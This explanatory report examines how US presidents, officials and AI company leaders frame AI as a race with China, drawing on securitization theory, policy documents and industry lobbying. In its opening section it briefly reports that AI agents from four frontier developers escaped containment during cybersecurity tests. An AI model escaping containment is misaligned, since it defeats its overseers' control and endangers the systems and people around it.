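# Heads of State, AI Company Leaders and the Framing of AI as a National Contest

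## What does it mean to treat AI as a matter of national security or prestige?

Private companies build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI), mainly to sell it. Yet presidents, ministers and the heads of those companies often describe AI as something a nation must win. In September 2026, US President Donald Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him as part of a wider American narrative that a race with China is already under way. Leaders who talk like this can have different things in mind, from a rival's weapons to their own country's reputation.

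The companies in this report are frontier developers, which train the most capable general AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that profit drives these companies, and the leading firms do not build weapons.

Governments care about AI companies partly because armed forces want what they make. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, announced a strategy to turn the US military into an "AI-first" fighting force, according to the Kroc Institute, a peace research centre at the University of Notre Dame. Governments also worry about cyberattacks, since a system that can repair software can often break into it too. Ben Hayum, in *Sovereign Agents*, a report for the think tank CNAS, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta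 each disclosed in summer 2026 that their AI agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests.

The economic stakes of AI may be larger than those for security or prestige. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine and expects its biggest long-run advantages to come from civilian uses, because productivity gains compound. The industrial revolution is the precedent. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but grew only 7 percent in Russia, which industrialised late. By 1914, Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. Chatham House (2026) finds that more countries, smaller powers among them, are now developing their own AI, partly because they fear depending on foreign technology.

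AI can also be a matter of national prestige, the standing a country gains at home and abroad when others see it lead, apart from any military or economic use. In his *Letter to Michael Kratsios* (2025), addressed to the White House science adviser, Trump warned that rivals want to usurp America's place as "the world's greatest maker of marvels". He invoked the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and the Apollo Moon landings. He also distinguished prestige from other motives more clearly than most political writing does. He credited the science policy of his first term with strengthening security and raising prosperity, and then, separately, with having "reaffirmed America's place as the world's preeminent technological superpower".

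### Three claims that travel together

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from conflating three claims that each need their own evidence: that AI has security uses, that AI is a contest with a winner, and that leading in AI shows national greatness.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI has security uses. But electricity has them too, and nobody concludes from this that one country must win electricity.

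The claim about a winner needs far more support. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the word "race" implies a finish line and that AI has none. The space race had one, a flag on the Moon. They argue that leads in AI shrink because knowledge spreads. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and four months later DeepSeek showed that it had mastered the same approach. Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead is worth having, much as a lead in any global industry is. They also concede that some technological leads last, citing stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines. But they think a lasting military victory in AI would require a country to disable its rival permanently.

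The strongest reply is that if AI systems can build better AI systems, and each generation speeds up the next, a modest head start might grow into a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Rendall and colleagues take this possibility seriously, though they also report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against an AI far smarter than humans. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, with chips and electricity as the eventual limits. So whether AI has a winner depends largely on how fast AI can improve itself, which we can't determine from a list of its military uses.

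The claim about greatness is a separate claim about what people admire. A government could be right that leading in AI impresses the world but wrong that its survival depends on leading.

In practice, leaders combine claims about security and prestige. The introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a "race to achieve global dominance", followed in the next two sentences by a claim that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will gain economic and military benefits and a reminder that America won the space race. PEASEC, a research group at the Technical University of Darmstadt, found a similar mix of economic interests, security interests and the pursuit of status in its study of the geopolitics of AI development.

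### Securitization

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, argues that leaders turn an issue into a security issue by declaring it a matter of survival. Other scholars at the time wanted to extend the word "security" from armies to poverty, human rights and the environment, while the book studied how an issue comes to be treated as one of security. As E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* explains, a person who names a ship or makes a promise performs an act by saying the words. In the same way, a leader who declares a threat to survival lifts the issue out of ordinary politics.

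The theory has five parts, and Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives their original definitions. An *actor*, usually someone with authority such as a minister, declares that a *threat* endangers the existence of something, called the *referent object*. The referent object must have a legitimate claim to survive. Often it is the state, but it can be an economy, a religious community or an animal species. The actor then calls for an *exceptional measure* that normal rules and procedures would not permit, such as secrecy, special powers or the use of force. Finally, an *audience* accepts or rejects the actor's case. Securitization requires the audience's acceptance, and until then the actor has only made a "securitizing move".

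Acceptance is also the weakest part of the theory. In *'Securitization' revisited*, Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka criticize its founders for never specifying how an observer could tell that an audience had agreed. Some researchers look for a change in policy, but policies change by degrees. There may also be several audiences. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, British Prime Minister Tony Blair failed to win over the public but obtained the formal agreement of Parliament, which he needed in order to act.

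The theory describes how people present an issue, not whether the threat is real. Traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorist attacks do, yet governments have securitized terrorism and treat road deaths as a fact of life. Terrorism is still a real threat, and a securitized threat from AI may be real too. The five parts look the same whether a president exaggerates a rival's progress or describes it accurately. *High vs. Low AGI (2025)*, a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities), argues that if AI comes close to giving armies a decisive advantage, talk of a security threat becomes more accurate, whatever the speakers' motives. Securitization is also not always a fault. Some critics of the theory want governments to securitize climate change because an emergency frees up resources.

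### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

Leaders can talk about danger without naming an enemy. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), a study of American texts on AI, adapts a distinction between threat-based and risk-based language. Speakers who use threat-based language describe direct harm to something valued, usually by an adversary, and appeal to survival to justify secrecy or unconstrained action. Those who use risk-based language describe conditions that could lead to harm, and recommend precaution, safety margins and regulation. Both differ from ordinary politics, in which people weigh competing goods and compromise.

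Suppose an AI model could help someone design a pathogen. An official uses threat-based language if they say that a hostile state will use such a model, so the nation must build a stronger one first. Another official might say that any careless user could cause an outbreak, so developers must test their models before release. The two officials are responding to the same hazard with nearly opposite policies.

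Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that talk of threats feeds a permanent sense of crisis and lets governments bypass normal decision-making, while talk of risks can spread a vague, lasting insecurity through everyday life. They also observe that many safety rules don't require either kind of talk. Requiring developers to report how they train and test large models, for example, resembles what regulators already demand of drug makers and airlines.

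Treating AI as a security matter also means different things depending on what the speaker wants to protect. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its concern was protecting humanity, which makes a rival government a possible partner. Speakers who want to protect the nation tend to treat that rival as the threat. The two aims can overlap, since a state that guards its own AI models against theft by a rival also keeps them from terrorists.

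### Arms race, innovation race, contest for prestige

"Arms race" has a fairly strict meaning in the study of war. Scharre uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which two or more nations of roughly comparable strength, with closely entangled foreign and defence policies, raise military spending at abnormal rates because of their rivalry and not for domestic reasons. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race it exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25. The naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before 1914 is a classic case.

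By that standard, Scharre found no AI arms race in 2021. One estimate put the Pentagon's AI research at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 percent of a budget of over $700 billion. That figure is old, and it measures AI's share of the budget, while Wallace's test concerns growth. But raising the whole budget's growth from 5 to 10 percent in one year would have taken about $35 billion in new AI spending, seven times the 2020 estimate. Private investment in AI is much larger, but most of it does not go into weapons. *The Geopolitics of AI-Driven Arms Races (2025)*, a collection of scholarly essays, takes a middle position, that AI intensifies several older military competitions, including nuclear deterrence, cyber warfare and air warfare, without forming a single race of its own.

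An innovation race is a contest to invent and adopt a technology first. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, prefer the term "geopolitical innovation race" for AI because they think the arms-race image distorts how the technology develops. CEPA suggests company revenue and market share as the most reliable measures of success. Several countries can do well by those measures at once, which is seldom true in a naval arms race.

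Prestige depends on recognition. A secret weapon may make a country safer, but it cannot raise the country's standing until others learn of it. A spectacular first can impress the whole world and have little military value. This suggests a rough test of motive, because a government should be willing to lead without publicity if it mainly wants security, but not if it mainly wants prestige.

In a security dilemma, one state takes a step to feel safer. Its rival cannot tell whether the step is defensive, so it feels less safe and responds in kind, and both may end up worse off than before. This can drive an arms race, but it can also happen without one. Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes military AI better than "arms race" does. In his example, an army that lets machines make decisions faster than people can puts pressure on its rival to do the same, even if the machines decide badly.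 Arming can still be the right choice, because it can deter an attack; the harm comes from how the rival reacts. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, which may make the rival's reaction harder to judge.

### One sentence, labelled

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with a passage by Trump. In its central sentence, he writes that global competitors are racing to exploit new technologies, and that the United States therefore has a national security imperative to achieve and maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Some of the theory's labels fit this passage better than others.

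| Element | In Trump's sentence | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Trump, as president | Clear |
| Threat | "our global competitors", who "race to exploit these technologies" | Present, but he names no country |
| Thing in need of protection | The United States and its "national security" | Arguably its rank more than its survival |
| Exceptional measure | "dominance" | A goal, with no measure attached |
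| Audience | None | The reader has to infer it |

China is the obvious competitor, although Emmie Hine, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*, counts only three substantive references to it in the plan. The danger is less obvious, since Trump does not suggest that the United States would cease to exist if it came second. It would lose first place, and whether its position is "unquestioned" depends on what others think, so his sentence about security also demands prestige.

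Trump first signed these words on 23 January 2025, in an executive order that the Federal Register (2025) printed as *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*. The order only set up an advisory council. The words there referred to AI, quantum computing and biotechnology together, and the passage went on to propose a remedy, which was to empower entrepreneurs, unleash the private sector and reinvigorate research institutions. The White House cut quantum computing, biotechnology and the remedy when it reused the passage.

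The plan's introduction proposes to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers", and Axios (2025) read the document as permission for industry to move as fast as it likes. Deregulation is an odd kind of exceptional measure, because the theory's standard examples give the state more power. Here the government mostly withdraws rules, often through ordinary procedures. There is still a looser link to securitization. *Mutually Assured Deregulation (2025)*, a critique of the race framing, contends that this framing turns policy choices with several legitimate answers into yes-or-no questions of national survival.

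One part of the audience, the technology industry, responded at once. The day after the plan was published, the White House issued *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a list of compliments from the industry that began with one from Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House picked the quotations, and many of the companies stood to gain from lighter rules, so the list is weak evidence that anyone had come to believe in a threat. Industry can also give a president only moral support. Trump would need legislators' votes for anything beyond his own powers, as Blair did in 2003.

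## How did American leaders come to describe AI as a race?

American officials and executives began describing AI as a contest with China in 2017, almost eight years before the AI Action Plan. They were responding to a plan that China's government published that summer. Every administration since has measured American AI against China's, but they have differed in how openly they said so and in what they thought winning would mean.

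### A Chinese plan and its American readers

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its AI plan on 20 July 2017, and DigiChina translated it into English as *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017). Under the plan, Chinese AI would keep pace with advanced levels elsewhere by 2020, some Chinese technologies would lead the world by 2025, and China would be the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wrote that developed countries were already treating it as a national strategy. It also admitted that China still lagged behind them and lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

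Four months later Eric Schmidt summarised the plan at a conference held by the think tank CNAS. Schmidt was then executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and chaired a board that advised the Pentagon on innovation. According to the transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), he said China meant to catch up by 2020, be "better than us" by 2025 and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. The State Council's actual goal for 2025 was more limited and covered only some technologies.

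The claims became stronger as others repeated them. CNAS's *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017), a commentary from that December, says China had announced that it would lead the world by 2025. Schmidt's own forecast also became stronger. In the transcript, he thinks China might catch up in five years and finds it hard to see how it could be ahead by then. In Breaking Defense's *Our Artificial Intelligence Sputnik Moment Is Now* (2017), a report on the same talk, he expects China to catch up in about five years and then pass the United States "extremely quickly". CNAS edited the transcript for clarity, so either version may be slightly inaccurate.

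Schmidt compared the situation to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shocked Americans and led to the founding of NASA. He said he didn't care whether Americans acted out of fear or a wish to lead, as long as the country invested. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, also made the Sputnik comparison when speaking to Breaking Defense. But Schmidt's remedies were mostly civilian. He wanted more money for basic research and easier immigration for scientists, including Iranians, whom he said he hoped to hire for Google. When a State Department official asked him about an AI arms race, he questioned whether there would be one. He also doubted that export limits would work, because many people understood the mathematics and AI had no equivalent of fissile material.

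China may have had its own Sputnik moment first. Harvard's Belfer Center uses the phrase for the victory of AlphaGo, a program from Alphabet's subsidiary DeepMind, over the world champion of the board game Go. Drawing on a book by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, the center traces China's targets to President Xi Jinping's reaction to that defeat. If Lee is right, Alphabet helped provoke the plan that its chairman later cited as a warning.

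### From "leadership" to "we must win"

The first Trump administration took up the theme within weeks. Its National Security Strategy of December 2017 described AI as "critical to economic growth and security", according to C4ISRNET's *Alexa, how does the US lead in military AI* (2018). The White House wrote of a "21st century geopolitical competition" in which America had to lead in technology. The strategy also called China a "strategic competitor". *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, finds that both parties have thought in terms of "strategic competition" ever since.

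He and Heeks reviewed 62 publications that discuss an "AI cold war" and traced the phrase to an October 2018 article in *Wired*. They distinguish it from "AI competition" because talk of a cold war presents the rivalry as a security issue. They searched only for works that use the phrase, so their review can't show how common it became.

Trump's first major order on AI, the White House's *Executive Order on Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), was milder. In it, he pledged to "sustain and enhance" the country's "scientific, technological, and economic leadership position", protect privacy and civil liberties, and work more closely with foreign partners. CGTN's *Trump signs AI initiative to ensure American leadership* (2019), a report by China's state broadcaster, noted that he wanted protection against "strategic competitors and foreign adversaries" but did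 not name any.

Congress had used a defence law to set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Schmidt chaired it and Work was his deputy, so the two men who had invoked Sputnik in 2017 now led an official inquiry. Their 13 colleagues included Safra Catz of Oracle and Andrew Jassy of Amazon, whose companies sell computing services to the government. The commission published its 756-page final report on 1 March 2021, according to The War Zone's *U.S. 'Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete' With China On AI* (2021).

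In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that "we must win" the AI competition with China. They called China a peer in many areas of AI and the leader in some applications. They also described a "values competition" and cited Chinese surveillance as a warning. The commission as a whole was more careful about the race metaphor. In the executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report*, the commissioners wrote that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon". They also recommended talks with rivals on how AI might make a crisis more dangerous, and wanted Russia and China to pledge that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

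The commission's report fits the theory of securitization better than Trump's sentence in the Action Plan does, because it names the threat and proposes costly measures against it. The commissioners wanted to double federal spending on non-military AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Schmidt and Work asked for perhaps $35 billion more for chip factories, and added that this was no time for "abstract criticism of industrial policy or fears of deficit spending". They came close to asking Congress to suspend its normal arguments about money.

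The commissioners also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in the most advanced chips. They proposed doing this both by improving American chips and by holding China back. In 2017 Schmidt had said that AI offered nothing physical to control, but by 2021 his commission had identified the machines that make advanced chips as something that could be controlled. It recommended that the United States and its allies coordinate their limits on exporting them.

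CNAS's *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) welcomed the report as the start of an overarching national strategy for technology. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* was hostile. It observed that the national media had barely noticed the report, but senior officials in both parties admired it because it confirmed what they already believed.

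### Biden's two vocabularies

President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on the safe and trustworthy development of AI mostly uses the language of risk. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells labelled passages of American texts by theme and compared the order with a text by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which they cite as its 2019 interim report.

| Share of all labels in the document | Biden's order | NSCAI text |
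|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% |
| Militarization | 1.60% | 10.67% |

"Risk" alone made up another 42 percent of the labels in Biden's order. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells counted 696 references to China in the commission's text.

But a year before the order, Biden's administration had sharply restricted the sale of advanced chips to China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the race framing, cites Axios reporters who found that every background conversation with Biden's top officials "came back to China". By its account, many in Washington had come to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and would give whoever built it first a decisive strategic advantage. Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for some of the think-tank work that spread these ideas.

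Vice President Kamala Harris used the language of both safety and competition in January 2025, a few days before she left office. *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order* (Harris, 2025) recalled that she had represented the country at the first global summit on AI safety, then said that her vision of AI in the public interest made it "imperative that the United States remain the global leader on AI". The order concerned data centres and power supply, which she tied to America's "competitive advantage". A commission that advises Congress on China had already gone further in 2024 by recommending a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of AGI, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note.

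### From "leadership" to "dominance"

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on his first day back in office. Three days later, on 23 January 2025, he signed the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). In his 2019 order, he had pledged to "sustain and enhance" a leadership position. In the new order's policy statement, which Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* reproduces, he pledged to "sustain and enhance America's global artificial intelligence (AI) dominance". Dominance is a stronger claim than leadership, since a country can lead a field without controlling it. The change may be partly stylistic, because Trump also called the United States "the global leader in AI" in the new order.

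Vice President JD Vance took this message abroad on 11 February, at an international AI summit in Paris. The first summit in the series, held in Britain in 2023, was about safety. Vance said he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety" but to talk about "AI opportunity", according to GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists his four priorities: making American AI the global gold standard, avoiding excessive regulation, keeping ideological bias out of AI and making AI good for workers.

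Vance warned of only one kind of danger. The American Bazaar quotes him as saying that "some authoritarian regimes" had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda. He promised to block them and to protect American AI and chips from theft. This is threat-based language, though he did not name the adversary.

Deseret News (2025) reported that Vance refused to sign the summit's final statement. Supporters of light regulation were delighted. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised his speech as a full rejection of Europe's cautious approach.

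The White House titled its July 2025 Action Plan *Winning the Race*. The three officials who signed the plan's introduction embraced the comparison with the space race, which the NSCAI had rejected. They ended by calling the plan "our roadmap to victory". One of them, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, called winning "non-negotiable" in a statement published by the White House (2025). The Hill reported that outside observers generally thought the administration was not exaggerating. One of these observers, from the investment firm Wedbush Securities, said, "It's an AI arms race".

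The plan still includes some of the safety work that Biden's officials favoured, but for a different reason. The White House wants government experts to test how useful the most capable models would be for cyberattacks and for building biological or chemical weapons, reasoning that the dangers in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. Biden's officials could have ordered the same tests as a precaution against accidents and misuse by anyone.

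### What would count as winning

Both administrations measured the United States against China, but they had different ideas of what winning meant. According to Transformer, Biden's officials saw AGI as the finish line, so it made sense to deny China the chips it would need to get there first.

Trump's advisers disagreed about AGI. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction". If AGI is not imminent, delaying China's laboratories is less valuable, and it matters more whose products other countries use. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The stack is everything needed to run AI, from chips and models to applications and technical standards. The White House's Action Plan offers all of it to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", and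 calls failing to meet their demand an "unforced error" that would send them to America's rivals.

This is a contest for customers, and nobody wins it permanently, because a country that buys American chips this year can buy Chinese ones later.

The White House still wanted to keep advanced chips and the machines that make them from China. The same part of the plan recommends location checks on advanced chips, new export controls on components of chipmaking machines, and tariffs to pressure allies that sell China what America will not. Wider sales make this aim harder to achieve because they create more places from which chips can be diverted to China. The White House partly acknowledges this when it asks for closer monitoring in countries where the risk of diversion is high.

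### Do agencies or presidents choose the words?

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells offer the most systematic evidence on who uses which language. They collected 25 "speech acts" from government bodies, scientific organisations and experts, and two news outlets (CNN and *The New York Times*). They labelled passages with 30 codes, some taken from securitization theory and others added after a first reading. "Security" came up 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135, "regulation" 457 and "adversary" 255.

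The code "regulation" appeared together with "risk" 66 times, with "threat" seven times and with "adversary" once. In these texts, at least, people who discussed regulation rarely discussed adversaries in the same passage.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's main finding about government is that civilian departments mostly wrote about managing risks, while national security bodies wrote about adversaries. Two texts did neither, including a 2024 State Department statement that treated AI as an ordinary policy matter. The researchers think an agency's mandate explains much of this difference. But they also consider the president's politics, since most of the threat-based documents date from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's.

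The sample can't separate the two explanations. An order that Trump signed in December 2020 on the government's own use of AI reads more like a text about risk, which counts against a purely political explanation. So does the NSCAI's final report, which appeared six weeks after Biden took office, although the commissioners had done most of their work under Trump. The orders of January 2025 support a political explanation, because the White House had also issued Biden's orders and only the president had changed.

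Readers should also treat the numbers with caution, because the sample is small and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells chose the texts by hand. They picked government documents that discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so "security" was bound to score highly. Longer documents count for more in the totals. Every American text they discuss by name dates from before 2025, so the study does not cover Trump's second term.

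### The nation or humanity

Most of the scientific organisations and experts in the study described a danger to humanity as a whole. Securitization scholars call this macrosecuritization, because what needs protection is larger than any state. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells put three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of scientists' meetings, in this category. The scientists warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity" but asked for research and international rules, which makes their language risk-based. The Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction is closer to threat-based language, because it lists AI alongside nuclear war.

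A few influential authors outside government wrote about the nation instead. In a 2024 essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the survival of the "free world" was at stake and that China was the main danger. Aschenbrenner also founded an AI investment firm, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note. Project 2025, a policy programme by conservative think tanks, described China in similar terms.

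Two arguments may explain why officials mostly spoke of protecting the nation rather than humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite the political scientist Nathan Sears, who argues that earlier attempts to rally states against threats to humanity failed mainly because great powers put their own security first. Buzan and Wæver, two founders of securitization theory, argue that a nation, unlike humanity, has a clear outsider to define itself against.

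Protecting the nation can also be a first step towards protecting humanity. Countries gave up their biological weapons programmes because they judged this to be in their own interest, and only later negotiated a treaty to ban such weapons. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells therefore think that how leaders define the threat and which measures they choose matter more than whether they want to protect a country or the world. This part of their article is an argument that they do not test on their 25 texts. They expect trouble when leaders care most about beating a rival to a transformative AI system. In the extreme case, a country that feared losing might attack its rival's data centres.

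In the Action Plan, the White House proposes that all institutions with federal research funding order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. This would benefit other countries as well as the United States, because it would make it harder to build a dangerous pathogen, and an outbreak could spread across borders.

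## How do AI companies use the rivalry with China in their own arguments?

Company leaders have cited Chinese competition when arguing against regulation since at least April 2018. That month Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), testified to the Senate because the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked him which new laws would help and which would not. Zuckerberg supported clearer explanations of how companies use data and more control for users, according to the U.S. Congress record of the hearing. He accepted that sensitive features such as face recognition need special consent, but said American companies must remain free to innovate in such areas, "or else we are going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

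Zuckerberg could point to real Chinese competitors. VentureBeat's *Mark Zuckerberg is betting AI will address Facebook's biggest problems* notes that SenseTime, a Chinese face-recognition company, had raised $600 million days earlier and become the world's most valuable AI start-up. The article also partly credits such companies' strength to their work for the Chinese government, which had built a face database of its 1.3 billion citizens. Looser consent rules at Facebook would not have given an American company anything comparable.

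### Requests for public money

Other executives have cited China when asking the government to spend. *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan* (Landymore) summarises an investigation by *The New Yorker* into Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. From 2017 on, Altman reportedly warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and argued that OpenAI could match it only with billions of dollars of public money. When asked for his source, he replied, "I've heard things." *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project. One official who looked into the claim concluded that it "was just being used as a sales pitch". Both accounts rely on the *New Yorker* article, and neither names the official.

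Landymore also describes a 2017 proposal by Greg Brockman, another OpenAI leader, to play world powers such as China and Russia against each other, perhaps by starting a bidding war for OpenAI's technology. Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, called it a "prisoner's dilemma" in which every nation had to fund OpenAI because refusing would become "kind of dangerous". OpenAI dropped the plan after some employees threatened to quit.

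The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* that read, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." The ad linked to a five-point plan. Transformer reports that Scale AI and Palantir, which supplies AI to armed forces, had both pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China. Scale AI received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon had its own reasons to buy AI, so the contracts don't prove that the argument worked.

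### What OpenAI and Google asked for in 2025

In February 2025 the White House invited comments on its upcoming AI Action Plan. OpenAI and Google replied on 13 March, and near the start of their submissions both quoted Trump's words about sustaining American dominance. OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, Chris Lehane (2025), warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in his submission, which cites China to justify each of its main requests.

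| What OpenAI asked for | The argument about China |
|---|---|
| Exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models, for companies that join a voluntary federal partnership | States can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones, so China benefits |
| Freedom to train models on copyrighted work under the "fair use" doctrine | Chinese developers will use the material anyway, and if Americans can't, "the race for AI is effectively over" |
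| Tax credits, loans and faster permits for data centres and power supply | China can marshal money and energy quickly, and global investment will otherwise flow to projects that its ruling party backs |
| Faster government purchasing, and custom models trained on classified data | China has ambitious targets for AI in its public administration, security and military |
| Strict chip controls on China, and looser ones for most other countries | China will pressure countries that need AI tools and infrastructure money to adopt Chinese systems |

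The arguments about state laws and copyright are both that a rule binding American companies but not Chinese ones shifts the advantage to China. On copyright, Lehane adds that Chinese developers probably have all the same data already, so a strict American rule would do little to protect authors. But such a rule could still make American companies pay authors. Lehane's claim that the race would be over also depends on how much worse American models would be if developers had to license their data, and he gives no estimate of that.

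Some of the other requests address delays that would be worth fixing even if China had no AI industry. Lehane writes that new power lines can take ten years or more to complete, and that federal security approval for AI products takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for the commercial equivalent.

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) makes nearly the same requests: more energy for data centres, a federal law overriding state rules on frontier models, copyright exceptions for training and faster government purchasing. Google wrote that policy would decide the outcome of a "global AI competition", but it named China only in a passage on patents, noting that foreign entities hold a growing share of American AI patents. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) found the same themes across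 the technology companies' submissions. OpenAI and Google have similar business needs and made similar requests, but OpenAI tied every request to China and Google hardly mentioned it. This suggests that the requests came from the companies' business needs and that OpenAI added China to make them more persuasive, though its executives may also have believed what they wrote.

The companies differed most on exports. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued an "AI diffusion rule" that sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but move more countries into the top one. Google, which sells cloud computing around the world, objected that the rule put disproportionate burdens on American cloud providers. OpenAI also asked the government to coordinate global bans on Chinese AI infrastructure, and it warned against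 building critical systems on models from DeepSeek. The warning may be good security advice, but DeepSeek also gives away models that compete with OpenAI's.

### State laws and election money

The state bill that OpenAI singled out was California's SB 1047 of 2024, which would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, paid for a website urging Californians to contact their legislators. According to Transformer, the site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but six months later OpenAI cited it as an example of the rules it wanted Washington to override. Lehane wrote that state legislators had by then introduced 781 AI-related bills in 2025.

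The industry has since taken the argument into election campaigns. In August 2025, Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It raised over $100 million to back candidates who share its "pro-AI agenda" and to fight policies that it thinks would help China overtake the United States in AI. The American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, ran Facebook and television advertisements in 2025 saying the United States was in an AI race with China. Its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead".

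*Mutually Assured Deregulation* identifies three unstated assumptions in this argument: that a lead gained through lighter rules will last, that the rules would slow companies down substantially, and that the extra speed would make the country safer. It disputes all three. Against the first, it notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in 13 months. The second assumption matters most for SB 1047, because nobody can judge whether the bill would have let China take the lead without knowing how much the safety tests would have slowed companies down.

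### Two companies, opposite policies

Two executives who agree that the United States must stay ahead of China disagree about whether it should sell advanced chips there. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, opposes the sales, while Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, supports them.

Amodei argues that America should withhold its advanced chips from China. He has warned that if China builds powerful AI first, it "could surpass us economically and militarily". Building such systems takes advanced chips, and China still depends on American ones. In a January 2026 essay quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), he wrote that China is determined to develop its own chip industry "one way or another", but that this will take many years. Selling it American chips, he argued, would not make it give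 up and would give it "a big boost" in the meantime.

Amodei had already placed export controls within a larger plan in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called the plan an "entente strategy" and credited the idea to a draft from the research organisation RAND. In Transformer's summary, a group of allied countries would scale up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. The allies would then offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits in return for becoming liberal democracies. Countries that refused would face a superior military equipped with AI. The plan works only if the allies' lead lasts long enough to bargain with and their rivals wait for the offer. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) warns that if China took the threat of Western domination seriously, it might try to seize Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made,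 before the gap grew too wide.

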